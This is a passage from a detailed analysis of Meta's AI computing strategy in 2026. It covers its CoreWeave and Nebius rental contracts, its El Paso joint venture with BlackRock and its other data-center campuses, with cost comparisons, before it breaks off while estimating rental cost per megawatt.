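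Cognition, a CoreWeave customer that makes the programming agent Devin, measured a smaller gain. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin produced up to 4.8 times the token output of a GB200 system on Cognition's own inference work, and 3.8 times for reinforcement learning. Cognition measured total output rather than output per megawatt, so its result does not contradict CoreWeave's. But a Vera Rubin rack uses more power than a GB200 rack, so if Cognition compared single racks, its gain per megawatt was below 4.8 times.

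Cognition's figure is probably the better guide to what Meta can expect because it comes from a customer's everyday work, though Meta's models and requests will differ. Any saving also depends on how much rent Meta pays. If a new rack produced five times as many tokens but cost twice as much to rent, each token would cost 60 percent less.

### Where Vera Rubin was running by late 2026

On June 1, 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced that it was the first AI cloud company to get a complete Vera Rubin rack working and validated. Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* that by July 22, racks were also running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. Nvidia also named Nebius, which had just received its first system in Finland. The version with Groq chips entered full production in August.

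Installing a working rack is only part of delivering a cluster to a customer, because a cluster is many racks joined by a network. CoreWeave's first customer for a Vera Rubin cluster was Cognition, which started using it in early September. CoreWeave announced this on October 1 at its conference in San Francisco.

Meta was therefore not the first to get Vera Rubin chips, but CoreWeave had promised it only "some of the initial deployments". If Meta's capacity begins in 2027, as SiliconANGLE reported, several cloud companies will have had the chips for months by then. Meta's machines could still be among the first large installations. Early access to new chips may have been one of Meta's reasons for renting, but CoreWeave's wording does not guarantee Meta a place ahead of other customers.

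### Which Meta products need inference?

Meta has far more users than most AI companies, and it is adding large models to products those people already use. Its apps had 3.64 billion daily users in October 2026. The usage figures below come from Meta's October call and its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held in July.

| Product | What the models do | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
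| Muse personal agent | Shops, handles email and calendars, and does other tasks for one person | More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up by October; about 25 percent used it on a given day |
| Meta AI | Answers questions in Meta's apps | Daily users up 60 percent by July, after Meta added Muse Spark; engagement per person more than doubled between April and October |
| Instagram recommendations | Identify the topic and tone of posts | Every public Reel and Feed post |
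| Business agents | Answer customers and complete sales | More than 1 million businesses a week in July |
| Advertising tools | Create and alter images and text | More than 9 million small businesses in July |

Muse is the newest of these and probably needs the most computing per user. An agent that books a trip has to read web pages, plan, and check its own work, producing many tokens that the user never sees. Zuckerberg called Muse "very compute-intensive to run". He said Meta was building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years, and he expected Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

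Going from 10 million users to a billion is a hundredfold increase. Even if each user needed a tenth as much computing as now, the total would rise roughly tenfold, so Meta would still need many more machines. The increase would be smaller if efficiency improved further and larger if each person used the service more.

The number of people who have set up Muse also overstates how many use it. A quarter of those 10 million people, or 2.5 million, use it each day. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported from internal data that, a few weeks after the launch, slightly more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Meta plans to reach a billion users, but Zuckerberg told investors that the growth rate was difficult to forecast.

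Meta AI has a much larger audience, and already had more than a billion monthly users in the autumn of 2025, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* of Meta's earnings call. If the 60 percent rise in daily users has lasted and each person now uses the assistant twice as much, total use has more than tripled. But Meta has not defined "engagement", and a user who spends twice as long with the assistant may not generate twice as many tokens.

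Recommendations and advertising also need inference, but not all of it is urgent. Meta can analyze an Instagram post once, soon after someone publishes it, and use the result for every viewer. A delay of a few seconds does little harm, so a distant rented site could handle this work. Choosing an ad is more urgent because the person is already looking at the screen. Meta used to score every possible ad separately, but in the second quarter of 2026 it introduced a system in which a language model predicts the best ad for each person. Meta would want to run this system close to its users and the data it holds about them. Some of this work may go to chips Meta designs itself.

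CoreWeave's announcement mentions none of these products, and Muse had not launched when Meta placed the order. Meta was reserving machines for demand it expected but could not yet measure. Zuckerberg explained in October that Meta wanted that demand to grow because training is "a large fixed cost", which Meta pays whether a thousand people use the finished model or a billion. The more Meta can charge for inference above the cost of running it, the more of its training bill it can recover.

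## What is Meta building for itself, and who owns it?

Meta's largest data center projects are Prometheus in Ohio, Hyperion in Louisiana, and two newer sites in Lebanon, Indiana, and El Paso, Texas. Meta designs and runs its data centers, but it doesn't own all of these sites outright. In Louisiana and Texas, it arranged for outside investors to own 80 percent of the venture that holds the buildings, and Meta will rent the space from that venture.

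### El Paso, from $1.5 billion to $14 billion

Meta broke ground on a data center in El Paso on October 15, 2025. It said it would invest more than $1.5 billion and create about 100 permanent jobs, and that construction would employ about 1,800 workers at its peak. Five hours later, Meta added a note that these figures covered only an initial phase. The site could grow to one gigawatt, but Meta had not yet committed to building that much.

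On March 26, 2026, Meta increased its investment to more than $10 billion and committed to the full gigawatt, expanding the October project rather than starting a new data center. It now expected more than 300 permanent jobs and a peak of more than 4,000 construction workers. Meta had not announced how much power the initial phase would draw, but at the finished campus's cost per megawatt, $1.5 billion would pay for only about 110 to 150 megawatts.

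A campus this large needs a lot of electricity, so Meta is working with the local utility, El Paso Electric, and with energy developers to add generation. It has promised to pay for as much clean and renewable electricity as the site uses, though the site may still draw power from gas plants on a windless night. Meta has contracts that will add more than 5,000 megawatts of clean energy to the Texas grid, but El Paso is only one of its three data centers in the state. The cooling system should need no fresh water for most of the year.

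By late July 2026, more than 2,300 people were working on the site. Meta had also brought in BlackRock, and the two put the development cost at about $14 billion. They expect to "begin" bringing the capacity online in 2028, which suggests part of the gigawatt may come later.

### Does the $10 billion include servers and chips?

The budget of little more than $10 billion that Meta gave in March almost certainly did not include servers, although Meta did not itemize it. In October, Meta had described the $1.5 billion as the investment in the "first facilities", which suggests buildings rather than the machines inside them. Meta was clearer in July, when it wrote that the $14 billion covers the buildings and the "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure", and did not list servers. If those parts alone cost $14 billion, the smaller March budget could hardly have covered them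 and the servers.

The Louisiana project suggests how much the machines might add to El Paso's cost. Meta put the cost of the Louisiana campus at more than $50 billion, but Bloomberg reported a total of $250 billion including chips and certain related items, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to build $14B El Paso data center campus with BlackRock* (2026). The difference of about $200 billion covers five gigawatts, or $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a fully equipped El Paso campus would cost about $54 billion. This estimate is rough because chip prices change and Bloomberg's "related items" could include costs that El Paso won't have.

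In July, Meta described El Paso as an investment of "over $10 billion from Meta", although its share of the $14 billion is only $2.8 billion. It was probably repeating the older figure from March, when it had not yet announced a partner. The $10 billion is therefore a poor guide to what Meta itself will pay for the buildings.

### How the BlackRock venture works

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, invests money for clients such as pension funds. Its arrangement with Meta is a joint venture with leaseback, in which outside investors own most of a data center and Meta rents it from the venture.

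Bloomberg reported in May that banks were preparing the financing (*Meta Taps Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan for New Data Center Deal*, 2026). Meta and BlackRock announced the venture on July 28 and expected to complete the deal within days. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta keeps 20 percent. They have agreed to split the development costs in the same proportion.

Meta had already bought the land and started building, so it contributes these assets, worth about $2.3 billion, instead of cash. BlackRock contributes about $4.9 billion in cash. Meta's share of these contributions is 32 percent, but it owns only 20 percent of the venture, so it takes back about $1 billion.

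| | Meta | BlackRock's funds |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution at closing | $2.3 billion in land and unfinished buildings | $4.9 billion in cash |
| Payment received at closing | $1 billion | None |
| Net contribution | $1.3 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Share of net contributions | 21 percent | 79 percent |
| Share of the $14 billion budget | $2.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Still to pay | About $1.5 billion | About $6.3 billion |

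The last four rows are calculations from the announced amounts. The shares miss 80 and 20 percent only because those amounts are rounded.

SiliconANGLE reported that BlackRock would make the $1 billion payment. Meta called the payment a "distribution", which would normally come from the venture itself. The practical difference is small because BlackRock is the only partner putting in cash at closing.

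BlackRock's funds will own 80 percent of the venture, mostly with borrowed money. *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the debt sale six days before the companies announced the venture, and the final amount was $12.5 billion. That is more than BlackRock's $11.2 billion share of the development costs, so some of the debt must be paying for something else, probably interest that falls due before Meta has a finished building to rent. In May, Bloomberg's sources had expected a package of roughly $13 billion, with a large majority of it in debt.

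The lenders appear to be relying on Meta. Sopaipilla Investor, a company created to sell the debt, is now selling it, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*. The credit-rating agency Fitch expected to rate the debt AA-, its fourth-highest grade, and S&P gave it a preliminary A+, its fifth-highest. The campus is half-built and has no other source of income, so the debt would be unlikely to earn these grades without a tenant as wealthy as Meta and Meta's promise about the value of the site.

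Meta gets the campus without paying for most of it during construction. *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares* (Riley, 2026) reported that Meta's capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its operations by about $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, had told investors in July that the company wanted long-term funding for AI infrastructure at a reasonable cost, and gave the BlackRock venture as an example.

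### What it would cost Meta to leave

Meta will rent the entire campus under leases with an initial term of four years and four options to extend, for up to 20 years in total. That implies each extension lasts four years, so Meta could leave after years 4, 8, 12 or 16. If a building opened in 2028, Meta could first leave it in 2032, the year Meta's latest CoreWeave order ends.

Four years is very short for a hyperscaler's lease. When Meta used the same term in Louisiana, Bisnow reported that these leases normally last at least ten years. The investors risk losing their only tenant while they still owe most of the money they borrowed to build the campus. They might then have to find another company that wants a gigawatt of space designed for Meta.

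Meta reduced that danger with a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay if the property is worth less than an agreed amount when the tenant leaves. In El Paso, the agreed amount starts at about $13 billion and declines over time. The guarantee applies during the first 16 years of the lease, "if certain conditions are met". Meta did not list those conditions for El Paso. In Louisiana, one condition is that Meta has ended a lease or let it expire, according to TelecomTV's *Meta Announces Joint Venture with Funds Managed by Blue Owl Capital*. The same is probably true in El Paso.

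Suppose Meta left after four years, when the agreed amount had fallen to $12 billion. If the campus was then worth $8 billion, Meta would owe up to $4 billion. If it was worth $12 billion or more, Meta would owe nothing. (The $12 billion and $8 billion are invented.)

The initial $13 billion is 93 percent of the development cost and slightly more than the debt. In the early years, Meta therefore carries most of the risk that the campus will lose value, even though it owns only a fifth. BlackRock's funds would still receive most of any increase in value.

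The right to leave after four years is most useful if Meta no longer needs the space but other companies do. If demand for AI computing collapsed everywhere, the value of the campus would probably fall too, and Meta would owe more. Its CoreWeave contract carries a similar risk only if Meta breaks it, whereas in El Paso Meta can leave by declining to extend the lease.

### The earlier deal in Louisiana

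Meta had already used this arrangement for Hyperion, its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, it formed a venture with funds managed by the investment company Blue Owl Capital. The terms in the table come from Meta, from Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) and from the newswire text in Fierce Network's *Investment firm to take 80% stake in Meta's Hyperion data center*.

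| | Hyperion, October 2025 | El Paso, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Blue Owl's funds 80 percent, Meta 20 percent | BlackRock's funds 80 percent, Meta 20 percent |
| Development costs | About $27 billion | About $14 billion |
| Investor's cash at closing | About $7 billion | About $4.9 billion |
| Meta's land and unfinished buildings | About $4.8 billion (estimate) | About $2.3 billion |
| Payment to Meta | About $3 billion | About $1 billion |
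| Initial lease | Four years, with options to extend | Four years, with four options to extend |
| Guarantee of the site's value | First 16 years of operations, with a cap | First 16 years of the lease term, up to a declining $13 billion |
| Meta's work for the venture | Manages construction and property | Manages construction and property, and handles administration |

The estimate comes from the ownership shares. If $7 billion was 80 percent of what remained in the venture, Meta's 20 percent was $1.75 billion. Adding the $3 billion Meta took out gives about $4.8 billion.

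In both cases, Meta chose the site and began construction, then sold most of the project to investors who borrowed to buy it. The bond manager PIMCO was among the lenders for Hyperion. Bloomberg put the whole Hyperion package at almost $30 billion, about twice the size of El Paso's.

Hyperion also helps explain why El Paso appears so expensive. When Meta formed the Louisiana venture, it initially planned two gigawatts there, according to Bisnow. If the $27 billion was for those two gigawatts, each cost $13.5 billion, nearly the same as El Paso's $14 billion for one. SiliconANGLE noted that Meta's other one-gigawatt sites have budgets of about $10 billion and suggested that El Paso's larger budget might pay for a more advanced design, which is also possible.

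A simpler explanation is that Meta's public investment figures are minimums that it is slow to update. *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that Meta had raised Hyperion's budget from $10 billion to $50 billion. Nine months earlier, the Blue Owl venture had already put Hyperion's development costs at $27 billion. Meta's figure of "more than $10 billion" for other sites may be just as out of date.

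The July increase also leaves some doubt about who will own the enlarged Hyperion. The Blue Owl venture was set up when Meta was starting with two gigawatts, and $27 billion would cover only about half of the new budget. Meta may add the new buildings to that venture, find other investors for them, or own them itself.

### Prometheus and Lebanon

Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is further along than the other projects. Two years ago, the site was an ordinary data center running web traffic. Meta has since turned it into a cluster of several hundred thousand GPUs, as *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) described in October. The GPUs are in several buildings, some older and some of a kind that Meta can put up quickly. Miles of optical fiber connect the GPUs so that they can work on one job.

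That job is mainly training. Meta used the completed first phase to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, and plans to train their successors there. Meta's engineers measure the cluster's performance by "goodput", roughly the share of running time that produces useful progress. Goodput was above 85 percent during the early, longest stage of training Muse Wonder and above 90 percent during the later reinforcement learning.

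Hardware and software faults account for some of the lost time. During these runs, the cluster averaged one interruption for every 47,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have stopped about every 28 minutes. Meta has since raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, or about 32 minutes between interruptions for a job of that size, which is still so frequent that restarting quickly matters as much as preventing faults.

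Meta plans about 1 million GPUs for Prometheus, which it describes as "gigawatt-scale". The finished cluster will probably need more than one gigawatt. A million Rubin GPUs would need 2.5 gigawatts at the power use Nvidia estimates for them, but Prometheus should need less because it also contains older chips that use less power.

Meta broke ground on the Lebanon site in February 2026 and expected to open it at the end of 2027 or in early 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026). The campus will cover 4 million square feet and could serve both Meta's AI projects and its social media business. On this schedule, Lebanon could open before El Paso, even though construction there started four months later.

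| Site | Planned power | Opening | Reported cost without chips | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, Ohio | About 1 gigawatt, probably more when complete | First phase already in use | About $10 billion | October 2026: hundreds of thousands of GPUs in place |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 5 gigawatts | Construction through 2030 under the 2025 plan | More than $50 billion | July 2026: budget increased fivefold |
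| Lebanon, Indiana | 1 gigawatt | End of 2027 or early 2028 | More than $10 billion | February 2026: construction started |
| El Paso, Texas | 1 gigawatt | From 2028 | About $14 billion | July 2026: more than 2,300 workers on site |

The Prometheus cost is SiliconANGLE's figure for Meta's one-gigawatt Ohio campus. The budgets for Prometheus and Lebanon appear to exclude chips, judging by their size. Meta is also planning a site in Canada that will cost about $9.1 billion and be its largest outside the United States, according to the Associated Press' *Meta plans billions for first AI data center in Canada* (2026).

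### Which chips go inside?

Nvidia supplies the GPUs that Lee and colleagues describe at Prometheus. The site has two types of Nvidia system, and a third, based on Vera Rubin, was due to arrive soon after October 2026. So Meta is buying Vera Rubin machines for itself, in addition to the early ones it reserved from CoreWeave.

In its own buildings, Meta can change how those systems are put together. Its first large system at Prometheus, Catalina, uses Nvidia's GB200 chips. Meta chose a version that divides the 72 GPUs between two racks and gives each GPU its own CPU, whereas the Vera Rubin rack described earlier has one CPU for every two GPUs. Catalina also gives each GPU more network capacity, which is useful when a training run spreads over several buildings. Dividing the GPUs between two racks should also reduce the heat in each rack, making the racks easier to fit into an older building.

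Meta is also using chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and developing its own, called the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). The stock-analysis site Belcourt, summarizing Meta's April 2026 earnings call, reported that Meta was developing more than one gigawatt of MTIA chips with the chipmaker Broadcom and would deploy a "significant amount of AMD chips". One gigawatt would fill a campus the size of the one in El Paso. This was a development plan, so it does not show how many MTIA chips were running in April.

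A company that designs its own chip can fit it to the calculations it does most often, such as ranking posts and ads, and leave out features that other buyers need. If the design works well, each calculation costs less. But the company's models may change during the years it takes to design and manufacture the chip. General-purpose GPUs are easier to adapt to new models, which is one reason to keep buying them.

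MTIA also gives Meta a reason to have buildings it controls. CoreWeave's data centers run on Nvidia GPUs, so Meta can't run its own chips on capacity it rents there under the usual terms. It needs space where it can install whatever hardware it likes, and a campus owned mostly by BlackRock works as well for this as one Meta owns outright. Li told investors in July that custom chips would give Meta "supply chain leverage", presumably because a buyer with an alternative can negotiate a better price.

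Meta may not have decided which mix of chips to use in El Paso. It told investors that for 2028 and beyond it was building data centers and networks first and deciding on servers later. By waiting, Meta can choose newer chips for El Paso, or buy fewer if demand for AI is lower than expected.

### What Meta will own

The four campuses will draw about eight gigawatts if they reach their planned size, counting Prometheus as one gigawatt. Outside investors own 80 percent of the buildings for three of those gigawatts: one at El Paso and the two originally planned for Hyperion. If Blue Owl's venture also takes in the rest of Hyperion, that total will rise to six gigawatts. It could rise further if Meta brings outside investors into Lebanon, as it did when it brought BlackRock into El Paso after presenting that campus as its own investment.

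When Meta talks about its own data center, it may mean a site that it designed, built and runs but mostly doesn't own. This makes little difference in daily use. Meta will be the only occupant of the El Paso campus when it opens and will manage the property, so it can decide what to install and which work to run. Ownership matters more when the lease comes up for renewal or the campus changes in value.

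The BlackRock venture is paying for the buildings and long-lived equipment in El Paso, so Meta will have to provide the servers. If Meta buys them at the $40 billion per gigawatt estimated from Hyperion, it will own about $43 billion of the roughly $54 billion invested in the campus, including its share of the buildings. BlackRock's funds will own the other $11 billion. Meta would then own a minority of the buildings and long-lived equipment but almost 80 percent of the whole campus by original cost, including the servers, which lose value fastest.

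Under the CoreWeave order, Meta owns neither the buildings nor the machines. When that order ends in 2032, CoreWeave keeps the chips and can rent them to someone else. If Meta left El Paso the same year, it could take its servers but might owe the venture for a fall in the buildings' value.

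## Who else does Meta rent from?

Meta also rents AI computers from Nebius and Google Cloud, and has reportedly signed for capacity from Crusoe. In early December 2026 it was close to two more deals, one with Google Cloud and one with Crux AI, a new venture backed by the investment company Blackstone and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta's deals with CoreWeave have the largest publicly known total among these suppliers, at about $35 billion, but the pending deals could change that.

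An asterisk in the table marks a figure that comes from unnamed sources or from press reports alone. A tensor processing unit (TPU) is an AI chip that Google designs.

| Supplier and date | What Meta rents | Value | Term | Hardware and capacity | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, September 2025 and March 2026 | Cloud service | Up to $35.2 billion | Until 2031 and 2032 | Nvidia GB300 and Vera Rubin; capacity undisclosed | Firm if CoreWeave delivers |
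| Nebius, late 2025 | Cloud service | About $3 billion | Five years | GPUs; capacity undisclosed | Signed |
| Nebius, March 2026 | Cloud service | $12 billion, plus up to $15 billion | Five years, with delivery from early 2027 | Vera Rubin; capacity undisclosed | $12 billion firm; the rest depends on Nebius's other sales |
| Google Cloud, reported in April 2026 | Cloud service | Billions of dollars* | Several years* | TPUs* | Reportedly signed* |
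| Crusoe, June 2026 | Computers or buildings | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 1.6 gigawatts* in Texas and Missouri | Reportedly signed* |
| Crux AI, December 2026 | Chips | Tens of billions of dollars* | Five years* | About 375 megawatts* of TPUs | Still in negotiation* |
| Google Cloud, December 2026 | Cloud service | Tens of billions of dollars* | Unclear | TPUs* | Still in negotiation* |

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), which advised Nebius on both of its contracts, gave the value of the earlier one. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported the first Google contract in *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026).

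The table is probably incomplete, because Meta's filings don't name its cloud suppliers. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to Meta's first-quarter accounts, reports that infrastructure contracts the company signed in April 2026 added about $24 billion to its commitments, but doesn't identify the suppliers.

### Computers, chips or buildings?

CoreWeave and Nebius sell Meta a complete cloud service, from the building to the running machines. Google Cloud does the same with TPUs.

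Crux AI, a venture in which Blackstone invested $5 billion of equity, plans to rent out 500 megawatts of TPUs in 2027. Meta would take about three-quarters of that, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The chips need a building and power regardless of who operates them, but it is unclear how much of the daily work Meta would do itself.

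Meta's filings list its building leases separately from its cloud contracts. These leases include colocation, which means renting space and power for one's own servers in another company's data center.

Crusoe is the hardest supplier to classify. According to Stan (2026), in *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting, Crusoe has agreed to provide about 1.6 gigawatts at sites in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri. Stan wrote that Meta would draw "computing power" from Crusoe, which sounds like a cloud service. But Crusoe specializes in building and running large data-center campuses, and its other customers include Oracle, Microsoft and Google, which have their own cloud businesses and servers.

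The size of the deal also makes a lease of buildings seem more likely, though neither company has confirmed it. Judging from Hyperion's costs, chips and related items cost roughly $40 billion per gigawatt, so machines for 1.6 gigawatts would cost about $64 billion. Crusoe would need enormous loans to buy them, whereas Meta already buys servers on that scale.

### How the Nebius contract compares with CoreWeave's

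Nebius, a Dutch neocloud, announced its larger contract with Meta on March 16, 2026. It will deliver $12 billion of dedicated capacity at several locations, using what Nebius (2026) called "one of the first large-scale deployments" of the new Vera Rubin chips. Meta signed its latest CoreWeave order 15 days later, and CoreWeave also promised it some of the first Vera Rubin systems at several locations.

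| | Nebius, March 2026 | CoreWeave, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | $12 billion | About $21 billion |
| Further purchases | Up to $15 billion | None disclosed |
| Start | Early 2027 | 2027, reportedly |
| End | 2031 or 2032, depending on when the five years begin | April 2032 for one part, December 2032 for the other |
| Who decides on extra capacity | Nebius, through its sales to other customers | Meta, which had an option and used it |

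If the five years start with delivery, the Nebius contract ends in early 2032, close to the first of CoreWeave's end dates. But Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) described the spending as "over the next five years". If those years start with the announcement, the contract would end in 2031 and Meta would have the machines for about four years.

The main difference is that Nebius is building the $15 billion of capacity for its ordinary cloud customers and intends to sell it to them first, according to Capacity's *Nebius inks $27bn AI cloud infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026). Meta has committed to buying what is left over. If Nebius sold $9 billion of the capacity to others, for example, Meta would have to buy the remaining $6 billion and would spend $18 billion in total. Meta would pay the $27 billion in the headlines only if Nebius found no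 other buyers.

This is almost the reverse of the option Meta had with CoreWeave. Meta will get little extra capacity from Nebius if demand for AI computing stays high, because other customers will have bought it. If demand collapses, Meta may have to buy all of it, just when it could rent elsewhere more cheaply. Its guarantee on the El Paso buildings carries the same kind of risk.

Meta probably accepted this to get the new chips early. Nebius described the extra purchases as made "in connection with access to" the Vera Rubin machines, which suggests they were a condition of getting them. Meta may also have expected to need the capacity anyway. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Susan Li told analysts that the company was short of computing and expected to remain so for the foreseeable future. A guaranteed buyer should make it easier for Nebius to borrow money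 for construction. Nvidia, which supplies its chips, had also announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius five days before the Meta deal, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026).

At the end of March, Meta reported that it might have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, less anything the supplier sold to other customers. Meta didn't name the supplier, but the amount and terms fit its arrangement with Nebius, so the entry almost certainly refers to that. The maximum was still $14.7 billion in Meta's October filing, so sales to other customers had apparently not yet reduced it.

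### What Meta has promised to pay

Meta's quarterly filings give two totals for future payments. The first covers non-cancelable contractual commitments, most of which don't yet appear as debts on its balance sheet. It includes cloud contracts, but also servers, network equipment, and headsets and glasses for Reality Labs, Meta's consumer hardware division. The second covers leases that have not started, mainly on data centers.

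| End of quarter, 2026 | Contractual commitments | Leases not yet started | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $237.7 billion | $182.9 billion | $420.6 billion |
| June | $349.3 billion | $279.0 billion | $628.3 billion |
| September | $454.5 billion | $355.7 billion | $810.2 billion |

Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* gives the June figures. For September, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) gives the commitments, and *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (金融界, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, gives the leases. The Chinese report's total of about $825 billion matches the sum in the table once the $14.7 billion of possible cloud purchases is added.

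Meta's contractual commitments rose by $107 billion in the first quarter, according to Belcourt, which attributed the increase to multi-year cloud deals and infrastructure agreements. The figure comes from an AI-written summary of Meta's April earnings call, so it is less reliable than the filings, but it is plausible. It implies that Meta started the year with about $131 billion of commitments. The increases in the next two quarters were similar, at $112 billion and $105 billion.

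The new CoreWeave order and the firm part of the Nebius contract come to $33 billion, or about 31 percent of the $107 billion first-quarter increase. Their share of new contracts was probably lower, because the $107 billion is net of any older commitments Meta paid off during the quarter. Most of the increase therefore came from other suppliers or from purchases unrelated to renting, such as servers.

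Much of the money is due soon. In March, Meta expected to pay $47.7 billion of its contractual commitments in 2027, and by September the figure had risen to $121.4 billion. The CoreWeave and Nebius contracts were already signed in March, so later agreements account for most of the increase. One multi-year purchase agreement also ties up $5 billion of Meta's cash funds until Meta meets its obligations. Meta has not disclosed what it is buying under that agreement.

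These totals are conservative in that Meta counts only the minimum it can determine when the amount in a contract can vary, according to 凤凰网's *Meta开启AI超级投入，未来支出承诺逼近7000亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting on the July filing.

### How large is CoreWeave's share?

The two disclosed CoreWeave orders total $35.2 billion, equal to 7.7 percent of Meta's $454.5 billion of contractual commitments at the end of September. That percentage depends heavily on what the orders are compared with.

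| Compared with | Total | CoreWeave's share |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual commitments, March 2026 | $237.7 billion | 14.8 percent |
| Contractual commitments, September 2026 | $454.5 billion | 7.7 percent |
| Contractual commitments and leases, September 2026 | $810.2 billion | 4.3 percent |
| Cloud contracts alone, if they were half of September's commitments | $227.3 billion | 15.5 percent |

The last row is closest to what most people would mean by CoreWeave's share of Meta's renting, but it is also the least certain, because Meta doesn't publish a total for its cloud contracts. If cloud contracts made up three-quarters of Meta's commitments, CoreWeave's share would be about 10 percent.

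The $35.2 billion may also be too high, since Meta may have paid part of the September 2025 order by September 2026. Counting only the $21 billion would reduce CoreWeave's share of the September commitments to 4.6 percent, but any orders that CoreWeave has not announced would raise that share.

The trend in CoreWeave's share is more certain than any single percentage. Meta's commitments nearly doubled between March and September, while CoreWeave disclosed no new Meta order of similar size. Unless Meta placed large unannounced orders with it, CoreWeave became a smaller part of Meta's plans during 2026, even though the value of its contracts had not fallen.

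### Why not buy everything from one supplier?

No single neocloud could easily have supplied everything Meta wanted. The reported Crusoe deals cover almost twice the power that CoreWeave had in service across all its data centers at the end of 2025. Crux plans only 500 megawatts for all of 2027. By signing with several companies, Meta can use the sites, grid connections and chip orders that each has already arranged.

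Renting from several suppliers also limits the damage from any one delay, though it makes delays more frequent. Suppose Meta rented equal amounts from four companies, each with an independent 10 percent chance of delivering late. The chance of at least one late delivery would be 34 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single supplier, but one late company would hold up only a quarter of the machines. The chance of all four being late would be one in 10,000.

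In practice, the delays would be linked. CoreWeave and Nebius are both waiting for Vera Rubin systems from Nvidia, so a fault in those chips could hold up both contracts. BTW Media notes that grid connections, transformers and permits can also delay a building after a customer has signed the lease, and several developers could easily be waiting for the same scarce equipment.

Google's TPUs give Meta better protection against trouble at Nvidia than a second neocloud does. They also put pressure on Nvidia's prices. Li said Meta's workloads differ widely in how much computing, memory and networking they need, and that Meta wants to run each kind on the chip that is cheapest for it. If TPUs are cheaper for some of Meta's inference, using both kinds of chip could save money even if neither supplier has delays.

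The savings have to cover the cost of extra engineering, because software tuned for Nvidia's chips needs changes and more testing before it runs well on TPUs. Meta is also deploying AMD chips and its own MTIA chips, so its engineers may have to support the same model on four kinds of hardware. Until they have adapted a model for TPUs, Meta can't run it on idle TPUs when the Nvidia machines are full. When an analyst asked Li in July how Meta combines rented capacity with its own, she explained why Meta rents but did not describe how the systems work together.

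Each supplier also has its own contract, with separate delivery dates, maintenance periods and rules on downtime. Meta has to check the security and finances of every company that will hold its data or models. Crux would need particular attention because it is less than a year old and relies heavily on debt. 财联社 reported that Crux has asked banks to raise its credit line from $22 billion to $29 billion because demand for its chips was higher than it had expected.

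Renting from Google carries a different risk because Google is one of Meta's closest rivals and competes with it in both advertising and AI. If Meta signs both pending deals, both will use chips designed by Google, and Google's parent company will have a stake in each supplier. Meta would then depend less on Nvidia and more on Google.

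## What does renting cost compared with building?

Renting from CoreWeave probably costs Meta about 20 percent more than owning and running the same machines would. This estimate rests partly on assumptions, and reasonable changes to them put the extra cost anywhere from almost nothing to about 60 percent. The amounts Meta committed in spring 2026, about $21 billion to CoreWeave and more than $10 billion to its El Paso data center, can't be compared directly because they pay for different things.

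### Why $21 billion and $10 billion don't compare

| | CoreWeave order | El Paso campus |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About $21 billion | More than $10 billion in March 2026, about $14 billion by July |
| What it pays for | The use of buildings, chips, power and operating staff | Buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment |
| Capacity | Undisclosed | One gigawatt |
| How long Meta can use it | Until 2032 | Up to 20 years under its leases |
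| What Meta still needs | Its own models and data | Servers, electricity and staff |

The El Paso data center would need about $40 billion more in chips and related equipment to do what CoreWeave's machines do, based on the cost per gigawatt estimated from Hyperion. But its buildings will still be useful long after the CoreWeave order ends in 2032.

A fair way to compare renting with building is to measure the rental price and the cost of ownership per megawatt-year, which is one megawatt of working AI capacity for one year. Neither Meta nor CoreWeave publishes either figure.

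### How many megawatts does $21 billion rent?

Meta's payments average $3.5 billion a year if they cover the six years from 2027 to 2032, or $4.2 billion if they cover only five. Converting those figures to megawatts requires a price per megawatt from a deal whose cost and power are both known.

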